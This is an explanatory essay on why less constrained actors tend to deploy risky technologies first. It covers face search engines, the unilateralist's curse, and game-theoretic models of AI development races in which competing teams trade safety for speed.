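# Why risky technologies tend to be deployed first by the least constrained actors

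## The claim and how it can be tested

Several firms, laboratories or governments often become able to use a dangerous new technology at about the same time. Their constraints range from strict laws and a public that would punish a mistake to almost none. A common worry, in medicine and weapons research as much as in AI, is that the least constrained will use the technology first because they have the fewest reasons to be careful.

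Face search engines, which use a photograph of a stranger to find other pictures of that person online, are a small recent example. Allyn (2023), in *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines*, reported for NPR that Google and Meta had both developed powerful ones. Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said as early as 2011 that the company was withholding its version because of what a dictator, for example, might do with it. But PimEyes, built by two hackers in Poland, offers face search to the public on a website, and the American start-up Clearview AI sells it to police forces.

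In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar claim about AI systems far more capable than any human. They argue that even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, so development may proceed "with the least cautious actor determining the outcome". They link this to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for harmful steps to happen too often when any one of many well-meaning actors can take them alone. They also argue that building such a system without regard for safety is faster and easier than building a safe one, so developers who disregard safety may build one first.

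The testable claim is that, among actors able to deploy a risky technology at about the same time, the less constrained tend to go first. Selection is the process by which this happens. Deployment means the first use of a technology on people, or in the world outside its developer's testing. A constraint is anything that makes an actor hold back from causing harm, whether law, liability, reputation, outside review or the actor's own aversion to risk.

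The claim describes a tendency, so a single careful pioneer does not refute it. If constraint had no effect on the order of deployment, the less constrained of two equally able actors would still go first about half the time, and the least constrained of five about one time in five. To support the claim, the least constrained actors must go first more often than that. Evidence of how constrained an actor was must come from elsewhere, such as the laws in force or what the actor said and did beforehand, because inferring it from the fact that the actor went first would make the claim true by definition.

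Inventing a technology is different from deploying it, since Google built a search engine that it did not release. The first company to deploy a technology also may not do most of the eventual harm. Clearview is a small company with police customers. If Google or Meta put face search on every phone, years after the first companies offered it, they might do most of the damage to privacy. Allyn reported that most people who watch the industry expect this to happen eventually, and that the large companies had also held back chatbots until OpenAI, then a much smaller firm, released ChatGPT.

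### What "least constrained" runs together

An actor can be weakly constrained in several ways, which do not always occur together. Risk tolerance is how large an expected harm an actor will accept for a given benefit. Accountability is how far others can make an actor answer for harm it causes and pay compensation. An actor may also have little to lose because it has no fortune, reputation or established business at stake. For example, a tiny firm in a country with strict courts is legally accountable but owns little that a court could take, while a secret government agency may have an enormous budget but no court that can hold it liable.

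All of these are hard to separate in the face search case. Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who wrote a book on Clearview, told Fast Company Middle East that its founders "were willing to do what others weren't", which sounds like risk tolerance. But Clearview was not beyond accountability. *After Clearview, more bad actors in A.I. facial recognition might show up* (Pressman, 2021) points out that a company with an American base and American investors has to deal with American law and public pressure. Clearview also had no older business to put at risk, whereas Google and Meta had very large ones.

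It is also unclear which of these held the large companies back. Schmidt's stated reason was harm to other people. According to IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told an internal meeting in 2021 that the ability to identify someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and needed a public debate. That could reflect conscience or concern for the company's reputation, and probably no outsider can tell which. The answer matters for policy because larger fines may deter a firm with a lot to lose but will do much less to deter one that can't pay them.

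### Two rival accounts

A lax pioneer is not in itself evidence of selection, because at least two other accounts could produce the same history.

According to the capability account, scruples hardly matter. New technologies are difficult and expensive to develop, so the actor with the most money, talent and equipment develops them first, and it deploys them because it can. If no one else could have deployed a technology at the time, constraint did not affect who went first, even if the first actor was careless.

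Much therefore depends on how often several actors are able to deploy a technology at the same time. The history of science gives some reason to think this is common. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 simultaneous discoveries, although according to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked them for being vague about what counted as the same idea. A newer method treats two papers as reports of one discovery when later papers keep citing them together in the same parenthesis. Clancy reports in *How common is independent discovery?* that this method found 10,927 pairs in the biomedical database PubMed, but that it is hard to convert that number into a rate. Also, two teams that can both discover something may not both be able to deploy it.

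A case can help us choose between the capability and selection accounts only if the most capable actor is not also the least constrained. A government at war may be both, and then the two accounts predict the same pioneer. Face search is a case where the most capable actor was more constrained, and it counts against the capability account, because Google had the technology years before Clearview became known and did not release it.

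On the loosened-rules account, the first actor to deploy need not be one that is usually laxer than its competitors. An emergency or secrecy has led it to suspend rules it would otherwise have kept. Rendall and colleagues also think that fear of a rival's decisive lead could push otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. Selection depends on differences between actors, while this account depends on how one actor's constraints change over time. A careful actor in a panic may well deploy before a careless one under no pressure.

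One experiment gives some reason to doubt that whoever deploys a risky technology first does so because of a fixed character trait. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in an imaginary race to develop AI. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced one step, or unsafe development, which advanced a step and a half and paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The opponent's choice in the previous round predicted who chose the unsafe option, but players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not. Players who had fallen behind also seemed more willing to take the risk. The patterns involving the opponent's choice and falling behind come from exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses had failed. People playing a short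 game are also a poor stand-in for governments, and unsafe choices in this game endangered only the player who made them.

### Why a list of scandals proves little

The obvious argument for selection, a list of notorious first uses by people under little restraint, is weak because it leaves out similarly unrestrained people who did not go first. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, demonstrated the same problem in political science. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast and kept organised labour under control, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries for labour repression, from 1 to 4, and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia alone, repression seemed to account for more than half of the variation in growth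 (an r² of 0.56). Across the wider set, the r² was 0.07 and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often, but the scholars had not looked at them. Geddes added that such a simple test could not prove the hypothesis false, only that the original cases gave no support for it.

A list of scandals also leaves out careless actors who never went first, careful actors who did, and technologies that nobody deployed at all. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) suggests that these cases are hard to find because people remember frightening new weapons and failures of arms control, but pay little attention to technologies that nobody built. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust". Some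 projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive, and others because of infighting. Maas finds only a few in which worries about risk, treaties, international standing or public opinion seem to have been decisive.

A technology's delay is even easier to overlook than its abandonment. AI Impacts' *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* covers geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. In each case, people passed up or delayed something worth on the order of hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars.

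The list also leaves out first uses that went around a refusal and ended well. In 1971 the physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe asked the Medical Research Council, then the main British funder of medical research, to support their work on human reproduction long term. *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support* recounts that the council declined on ethical grounds and kept to that policy through the 1970s. The two men continued with private money, and Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in 1978. The history *Robert Edwards* describes ten to fifteen years of largely hostile reactions from scientists and doctors. If the first births had gone badly, this would probably be a standard example of reckless pioneers who found a funder with fewer objections.

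People judge recklessness differently once they know the result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave 692 people a story about a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but that kills 8% of those who have it. Some read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the physician's decision to operate scored 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. The gap appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Even after a failure, the average stayed above zero, so the bad result did not make the decision seem inexcusable to most readers. A historian who calls a pioneer careless after the deaths are known may be influenced in the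 same way, which is a further reason to look for evidence of constraint in records made before anyone knew how things would turn out.

Case studies can still be useful. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a paper on selection bias in qualitative research, cautions that debates about the problem often stall on misunderstandings about what the outcome is and which cases belong in the comparison. For this claim, researchers can define both in advance. The outcome is which actor deployed the technology first, and the comparison cases are the other actors who could have done so.

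### The matched comparison

A matched comparison is a case in which two or more actors could do the same thing at about the same time but differed in constraint. Because their abilities were roughly equal, the capability account can explain little of the difference in what they did. Bikard, who studies innovation, proposed a similar method in 2020, which he called "twin studies" of ideas. He reasoned that when two people reach the same idea at about the same time, comparing what later happens to each version can show the effect of their different surroundings, much as comparing the lives of identical twins does.

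Five questions put the cases on a common footing:

1. Who could do it? A working system, the money and the materials count as ability, and a good idea alone does not. It also matters whether one actor became able sooner because it had skipped the safety work, since constraint would then have shaped ability itself.
2. Who held back, and why? The best evidence dates from before the outcome and distinguishes fear of the law, say, from dislike of the risk.
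3. Who went first? This means the first to deploy, who may be neither the inventor nor the best-known user. Whether that actor was following its ordinary rules at the time bears on the loosened-rules account.
4. How long was the lag, meaning the time between one actor's decision to hold back and another actor's deployment of much the same thing? A lag of years gives legislators and researchers time to prepare. After a lag of weeks, holding back has achieved little except to change who goes first.
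5. What followed? Harm belongs here, along with any penalty for the pioneer and any change of mind among those who had held back.

Finding cases remains a problem because no register exists of actors who could have deployed a technology and quietly chose not to. Google's decision is on record because Schmidt talked about it. Gisselquist's *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* notes that writers on method tend to assume researchers pick their pairs systematically from a known population, which is not possible here. Matched comparisons can establish that selection happens and help to explain how, but a handful of them cannot reliably show how often it happens.

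Google and Meta were able to deploy face search but held back, partly because of the danger to the public and partly because of controversy. Smaller and less established firms went first. Google had made its decision by 2011, and Clearview became publicly known in January 2020. Biometric Update's *The promise and hazard of facial biometrics played out* reports that Clearview by then had subscribers and more than 3 billion photographs scraped from public websites. The lag was therefore nine years or somewhat less. With a gap that long, the case fits the claim only loosely, because nothing indicates that a start-up could have built the same engine in 2011. The better reading is that Google declined to deploy and that Clearview, which was less constrained, went ahead once it was able to.

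The legal disputes that followed are still unsettled. In July 2026, a US federal appeals panel threw out the settlement of a privacy suit against Clearview (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*). Burt reported that October that the company was still fighting a fine from Britain's data protection regulator, and that it said an order to delete its data could put it out of business (2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

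## Many independent deciders: why the most willing one settles the matter

When several actors judge separately whether to deploy a technology, and any one of them can act alone, someone may deploy a harmful technology even if all of them are equally careful and want the best for everyone. Clearview's decision to go ahead after Google had held back therefore doesn't by itself show that Clearview was less scrupulous.

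Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the dangers outweigh the benefits. The twentieth disagrees and sprays, which affects everyone. It may have done so only because its estimate was the most optimistic, not because it was selfish or reckless.

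### The model

Suppose N actors are each considering the same step. Its true value to the world is V, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Nobody knows V, so each actor makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error, d, and proceeds if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative.

An actor therefore proceeds when V + d is greater than 0, or in other words when d is greater than −V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, each actor holds back with probability F(−V). All N hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the probability that at least one of them acts is

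P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with errors that follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If V = −1, the step's harm is about the size of a typical error. F(1) is about 0.84, so a single actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. If every actor is just as careful as that one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 50% with four actors, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

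The effect is strongest when the harm is small compared with the uncertainty. At V = −3, the chance that at least one of twenty actors would make the mistake is less than 3%. Extra actors help when the step is good. At V = 1, a lone actor would wrongly pass it up 16% of the time, but five actors would all do so only about once in 10,000.

Auctions have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth, and so tends to pay too much. As the number of independent estimates grows, their average gets closer to the true value, while the highest estimate tends to exceed it by more. If five actors estimate the value of a step with standard normal errors, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 above the true value, which is enough to make a step worth −1 look slightly beneficial to the most optimistic actor.

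### One actor with a lower bar

So far, only chance has determined which actor goes first. Bostrom and colleagues do not work out the case where one actor also tolerates more risk, but their formula extends easily to it. Suppose four of five actors still require an estimate above 0, while the fifth proceeds on any estimate above −1. The fifth might expect a private gain that offsets the harm to others, or know that nobody can make it pay for that harm. Then not everyone is acting for the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, noted that self-interest adds a second way to go wrong, because a step can be good for the actor and bad for everyone else.

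If V is −1, the fifth actor proceeds half the time, since its estimate is as likely to be above the true value as below it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so someone acts 75% of the time. The fifth acts in two thirds of those cases and acts alone in one third of them. If chance decides the order among willing actors, the fifth goes first in 49% of the cases in which anyone acts, and each of the others goes first in 13%. If all five had the same tolerance, each would go first in 20% of such cases.

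Better evidence reduces error but has much less effect on tolerance. If the typical error is half as large, the chance that one of five equally cautious actors takes the harmful step falls from 58% to 11%. With the tolerant actor in the group, it falls only from 75% to 54%, and when anyone does take the step, the tolerant actor is now among them 92% of the time.

Historians can look for evidence of whether error or tolerance better explains who goes first. If it is mostly error, the pioneers should vary from one technology to the next, and their private records should show that they expected the step to do good. If it is tolerance, the same kinds of actor should keep going first, even where everyone understands the risks.

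### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. An actor who wants to serve the common good and knows that others could take the same step should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest several ways to do this.

The actors could pool their information. The average of five independent errors is usually much smaller than a single error, so five actors who share their estimates will rarely all be misled. But actors may not know who the others are, and people often still disagree after a full discussion. Sometimes sharing the information is dangerous, as some physicists believed in 1939 when they argued over whether to publish results on nuclear fission.

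They could also hold a binding majority vote, so one actor's wild overestimate would not decide the outcome. If a vote is impossible, each actor can imagine one and proceed only if it expects most of the others to approve.

The table gives the chance, under different arrangements, that someone takes a step with V = −1. The figures follow from the paper's assumptions but do not appear in the paper.

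| Arrangement | Five actors who require an estimate above 0 | Four such actors and one that accepts −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 58% | 75% |
| All share their estimates, then each decides | 1% | 50% |
| All obey a majority vote | 3% | 7% |

Sharing information almost eliminates the mistake among equally cautious actors, but the tolerant actor still goes ahead half the time, now knowing more about the harm. A vote restrains that actor only if it accepts the result, and it has the least reason to do so. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries voting on a geoengineering project that one of them intends to carry out whatever the result. They suggest there may be a case for excluding that country from the vote, though exclusion would not stop it from going ahead.

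They also point out that a vote among those able to act may be biased from the start. Some people will have judged the technology dangerous and stopped developing it, so they have no vote. Those still able to deploy it are then more favourable to it than the original group was.

An actor that cannot communicate with the others can still raise its own threshold. Its decision matters only if everyone else holds back, and if they do, they probably saw something discouraging. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold by assuming that V and the errors each follow a standard normal distribution, and that everyone knows this and uses the same rule. Two actors should then each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four an estimate of at least 1. With four actors and V = −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance of a mistake from 50% to 9%. But at V = 1, it raises the chance that all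 four pass up a good step from less than 0.1% to 6%.

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers 15 scientists who could each publish the same paper. The paper is equally likely to be helpful or harmful, and each scientist's impression of it is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable impression published, a harmful paper would come out 99% of the time. But a rational scientist who expected the others to do this would stay silent, because the choice would matter only if all 14 of them had an unfavourable impression. If everyone reasoned this way, the others' silence would be no evidence against the paper, and the scientist should publish after all. The post finds a stable strategy between these two, in which each scientist with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of about 15%. By its formulas, a harmful paper then appears about 43% of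 the time. A majority vote would let one through only about 2% of the time, so even rational actors do much better by consulting each other.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants who shared a goal but had different information usually acted alone too often. They needed only a slight expected benefit to go ahead, even when others might know more. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad outcome partly offset this tendency, and it reduced the excess when only a few people could act and knew that the stakes were high. An actor that nobody will blame may well not feel this reluctance.

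In one of the games, a group opened the default box unless at least one member chose the other box. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava simulated this game using the experimental data. In a group of three, players should be about 75% sure before they override the default, and simulated players who behave like the participants require about 76%. In a group of forty, players should be 96% sure, but the simulated players require only 77%. The simulated players hardly adjust for group size, which is the most important factor in the model.

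The last remedy is to defer to institutions. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines. Laws can also move a decision from individuals to a legislature or a regulator.

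But national laws apply only within a country's borders. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if everyone defers to national law on an international matter, the problem reappears between nations, because the country with the most favourable view of the step is the most likely to allow it. If twenty countries judged independently, the 97% figure would apply to them too. An experimenter who can move between countries needs only one to permit the work.

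### The historical objection

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. People who defied their contemporaries produced much of what we now regard as progress. In the 2013 version they admitted that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, and they called this embarrassing. The 2016 version omits Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to the study presumably opposed leaking it, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them.

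One of their several replies is that people may remember defiance better when it succeeded, especially if the successes were spectacular and the failures more common but duller. This is plausible, but they don't count the successes or the failures.

The curse may also have done good by offsetting an opposite bias. If past scholars deferred too much to authority, an extra push towards acting alone would have brought them closer to the right balance, and removing the curse would help only if the excessive deference had gone too. The 2013 version compares removing the curse alone to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. Bostrom and colleagues think science now rewards originality enough for the curse to be the larger danger. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people's instinct to conform may already correct for the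 curse.

The 2013 version also suggests that humanity may have been lucky. Even centuries of success could be luck if the outcomes are correlated, because they would then amount to something like a single large bet on science that happened to succeed.

They suggest that the imagined vote in Ellsberg's case could include outsiders, many of whom might have favoured the leak. That could reconcile the leak with the principle, but it weakens the principle, because an actor who can choose whose imaginary votes to count will often be able to find a majority.

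The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes the objection further. It points out that dissenters still face punishment, group loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, and argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. Its examples of admirable unilateralists include Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. Like a list of scandals, this list is selective, because it picks out people whose defiance we already admire. Tubman and Schindler also faced opponents with very different aims, while the model concerns people who share a goal and disagree about how to reach it.

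The essay accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but holds that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor there. One of the original paper's cases is an exception. According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked by the late 1970s, and all of them kept it secret. *The Progressive*, a small American political magazine, thought this secrecy kept nuclear policy out of public view. Its reporter Howard Morland, who had taken five undergraduate science courses and had no security clearance, pieced together a design in about six months from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons facilities.

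The US government won a court order against publication in March 1979. That September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had independently worked out a design as a hobby. The government then dropped its case, and Morland's article appeared in November. A ban on one publisher could not protect a secret that others could work out, and more people could work it out than officially knew it. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether publication did more harm than good. Ellsberg had been willing to defy the authorities in his own case, but he told Morland that bomb designs should stay secret.

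### Where the curse matters in practice

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, accepted the argument but doubted that it matters everywhere. He pointed out that a single city might be able to afford a geoengineering project but seems very unlikely to start one against the wishes of the rest of the world. Governments have long experience negotiating over shared problems such as pollution, and negotiating also leads them to compare their estimates. Markets even benefit from over-optimistic entrepreneurs, because most failures cost society little and a few successes are worth a lot.

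Armstrong expected the curse to matter most for small chances of disaster, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Rare disasters leave little data, so people rely on models whose results can differ widely, which makes an extreme estimate more likely. Armstrong placed future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three categories.

Armstrong also argued that large technology companies should worry more about the curse than small ones, because they can release a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw it. But Clearview, a small company, is still fighting its British fine, which gives some reason to doubt that regulators can easily remove small companies' products.

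The model also exaggerates the danger when actors share sources of information. If all five made exactly the same error, they would behave like one actor, and the chance of a mistake at V = −1 would return to 16%. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two actors' errors, the chance is about 41% for five actors, compared with 58% if their errors are independent, and about 65% for twenty, compared with 97%. But correlated errors also make agreement less reassuring. With the same correlation, five actors who pooled their estimates would still make the mistake about 10% of the time, compared with 1% for independent errors. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gave the example of a population in which 90% take their opinion from the same guru, so their agreement carries little more weight than the guru's own view.

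Shared errors do not restrain an actor with a lower threshold. If all five actors make the same estimate and the fifth will act on an estimate as low as −1, someone still acts half the time, and the fifth is always among those who do.

In the basic model, everyone also decides without seeing what others have done. Real actors can often wait and learn from early results. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because many later tests exist to catch such problems. Bostrom and colleagues agree that the curse is milder when people can undo a mistake, though the harm may come before anyone notices it.

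Early results can also mislead, as they may have with Australia's rabbits. According to Bostrom and colleagues, Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, released rabbits for hunting in 1859, something many others could have done but had not. They quote him as saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Later genetic work changes this story. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues point out in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (2022) that settlers had brought rabbits to Australia repeatedly since 1788. Most of these were domestic animals, and nearly all the populations died out or failed to spread. Austin's consignment of 24, however, included wild rabbits from England. Of 62 rabbits sampled across mainland Australia, 57 belonged to one genetic group, which the researchers traced to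 Austin's release.

Others had been introducing rabbits for seventy years before Austin did, so he was not the one optimist among many people who held back. Their experience gave little warning of what a better-adapted rabbit would do. Repeated attempts can raise the risk even when nobody's judgement gets worse, because one of them may involve a more dangerous version of what was tried before.

The chance to learn from others gives each actor a reason to wait, but fear of what others may do can push it to act early. In Pitsuwan's *Intergenerational experimentation and catastrophic risk*, successive generations decide how far to experiment with a technology that benefits them but may cause a temporary catastrophe. They are more cautious because they can learn from each other's experiments, but they also experiment pre-emptively because those experiments affect their own payoffs. They may experiment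 too much or too little, depending on what each generation expects of the others.

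## Racing: how rivalry and position change the willingness to take risks

In the basic model of the unilateralist's curse, nobody gains by being first. But many technologies give whoever deploys them first an advantage, such as a market or military one. Each competitor then has a reason to cut back on safety, and the reason gets stronger as a rival gets closer.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this trade-off between safety and speed in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model was meant for teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but they thought it could apply to any technology where finishing first brings a large advantage.

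### The model

Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins the race and deploys the technology, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

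Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with haste. Abandoning all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which equals the whole range of capability at μ = 1 but only a tenth of it at μ = 10.

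Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other.

**No information.** If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

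s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams each choose 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%.

**Private information.** If each team knows only its own capability, x, its safety is

s = x/(en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Even a team with the highest possible capability is only as careful as every team was in the first case, and weaker teams take more risk because they know they are probably behind.

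**Public information.** If everyone's capability is public, what matters is the gap, Δ, between the top two teams. The runner-up will not cut its safety below 1 − e times the leader's, because winning would then be worth less to it than letting the leader win. The leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead of a runner-up willing to go that far, which leaves it with

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1 the runner-up would abandon all its precautions to win, so a leader that is 0.1 ahead can afford a safety level of only 0.1.

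The table applies the formulas to races with e = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Private information | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Public information | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

The race in this model is always safest when teams have no information about capability, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. At μ = 4, public information is the most dangerous, because a leader takes risks whenever any one rival is close behind. With private information, the winner takes large risks only if its own capability is low, which is unlikely because all the other teams would have to be even weaker.

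The danger depends heavily on enmity (e). At μ = 1, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the danger for two teams that know neither their own strength nor each other's. With private information the danger falls from 67% to 56%, and with public information it falls from 67% to 42%. At this lower enmity, teams are therefore safer knowing each other's strength than knowing only their own.

### The reckless team does not win

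In this model, when teams have private information, the most capable team always wins. It is also the most careful, because its skill lets it give up less safety. The model therefore does not explain why reckless actors go first.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds and the loser's one third, so their safety averages one third and one sixth. The chance of disaster is therefore 67%, but it would be 83% if the loser deployed the technology instead. The most capable team also wins when capabilities are public, and it is at least as careful as the runner-up. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all are equally careful.

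Capability therefore determines who goes first, as in the capability account, and rivalry makes every team less careful, as in the loosened-rules account. Selection plays no part, because Armstrong and colleagues gave all the teams the same enmity and fear of disaster.

For selection to happen, teams must differ in how much safety they give up, for reasons other than skill. Suppose there are two teams with capabilities between 0 and μ, and one of them, being less constrained, always takes δ less safety than the other. It loses only if its rival is more capable by more than δ. The chance that it wins is therefore

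1 − (μ − δ)²/(2μ²)

as long as δ is no larger than μ. For δ = 0.5, the laxer team wins 88% of the time at μ = 1, 60% at μ = 5 and 52% at μ = 20. Selection fades as skill matters more.

Selection adds less danger as μ, the importance of skill relative to safety, rises. Suppose the careful team's safety is 0.8 and the lax team's is 0.3. If each were equally likely to win, the chance of disaster would be 45%. Because the lax team wins more often, the chance is 64% at μ = 1 and 50% at μ = 5. Selection should therefore be strongest where precautions take up much of the time and money and the competitors have similar skills, and weak where hardly anyone can make the technology work.

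This calculation assumes that the careful team ignores what the lax one does, but a lax competitor can lead more careful ones to lower their own safety standards. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race, assuming that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. They find that a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy.

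Whether a careful team raises the risk of disaster by cutting safety to compete with a laxer rival depends on how lax the rival is. Suppose two teams know nothing about capability, with e = 1 and μ = 1. The careful team would choose a safety level of 0.5 against a similar rival, but one third against a rival that takes no precautions. Against that rival, lowering its level from 0.5 to one third raises its chance of winning from 13% to 22%. The overall chance of disaster falls slightly, from 94% to 93%, because the careful team wins more often and its version is still safer than the rival's.

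But if the rival's safety is fixed at 0.3, the chance of disaster is lowest, at 63%, when the careful team chooses a safety level of 0.63. The team does best for itself at 0.43, which raises the chance to 65%. A developer may therefore be right that the world is better off if it wins, and still cut more corners than that argument justifies.

### Luck, and dangerous losers

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

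exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is half a point ahead wins 62% of the time at m = 1 and 99% of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the result is the original model for two teams.

Luck gives weaker states a chance of winning, and weaker states take less care when information is private. But luck also makes cutting corners less worthwhile, because a higher score doesn't guarantee victory. The second effect is usually larger, so the risk of disaster tends to rise with decisiveness, m. As m approaches zero, both states take full precautions.

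Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that races should be safest early on, when nobody knows what will work, and most dangerous near the end. Their main example is the wartime race for the atomic bomb. They also find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In one simulation with high enmity, private information becomes safer when decisiveness (m) rises above about 6.

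They then relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a loser's tests may be dangerous too. Suppose the safety of both states counts equally, neither knows its capability, luck plays no part, and e = 1 and μ = 1. Each state then chooses a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. They choose less safety because half the benefit of a state's precautions goes to its rival if the rival wins.

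This version also produces a kind of selection among states with identical preferences. When each state knows only its own capability and enmity is below the maximum, weak states become more careful, because their safety now matters even if they lose. Moderately strong states become the least careful, and they are also more likely to win than the weak ones.

### Which laggards gamble

An actor that is losing a race has less to lose from a disaster than one that is winning, but it will not necessarily gamble. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a lagging state's decision to deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks depends on its enmity towards the leader and on how far behind it is.

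A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, because cutting corners is unlikely to bring victory or victory is not worth the danger. A highly hostile laggard that is closer to the leader will gamble on cutting corners to gain an advantage. If it catches up, the shared risk falls because it no longer needs to gamble.

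In the earlier model, enmity (e) makes the laggard more willing to take risks because it lowers the payoff from losing. If the leader is sure to succeed, the laggard can expect 1 − e from losing. At e = 0.2 that payoff is 0.8, so losing is better than winning with a version that has a 50% chance of disaster. At e = 0.9 the payoff from losing is only 0.1, so the laggard would do better to take the same risk and win.

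Helping a laggard may therefore reduce the danger if the laggard would otherwise gamble, or increase the danger by bringing a state that had given up back into the race.

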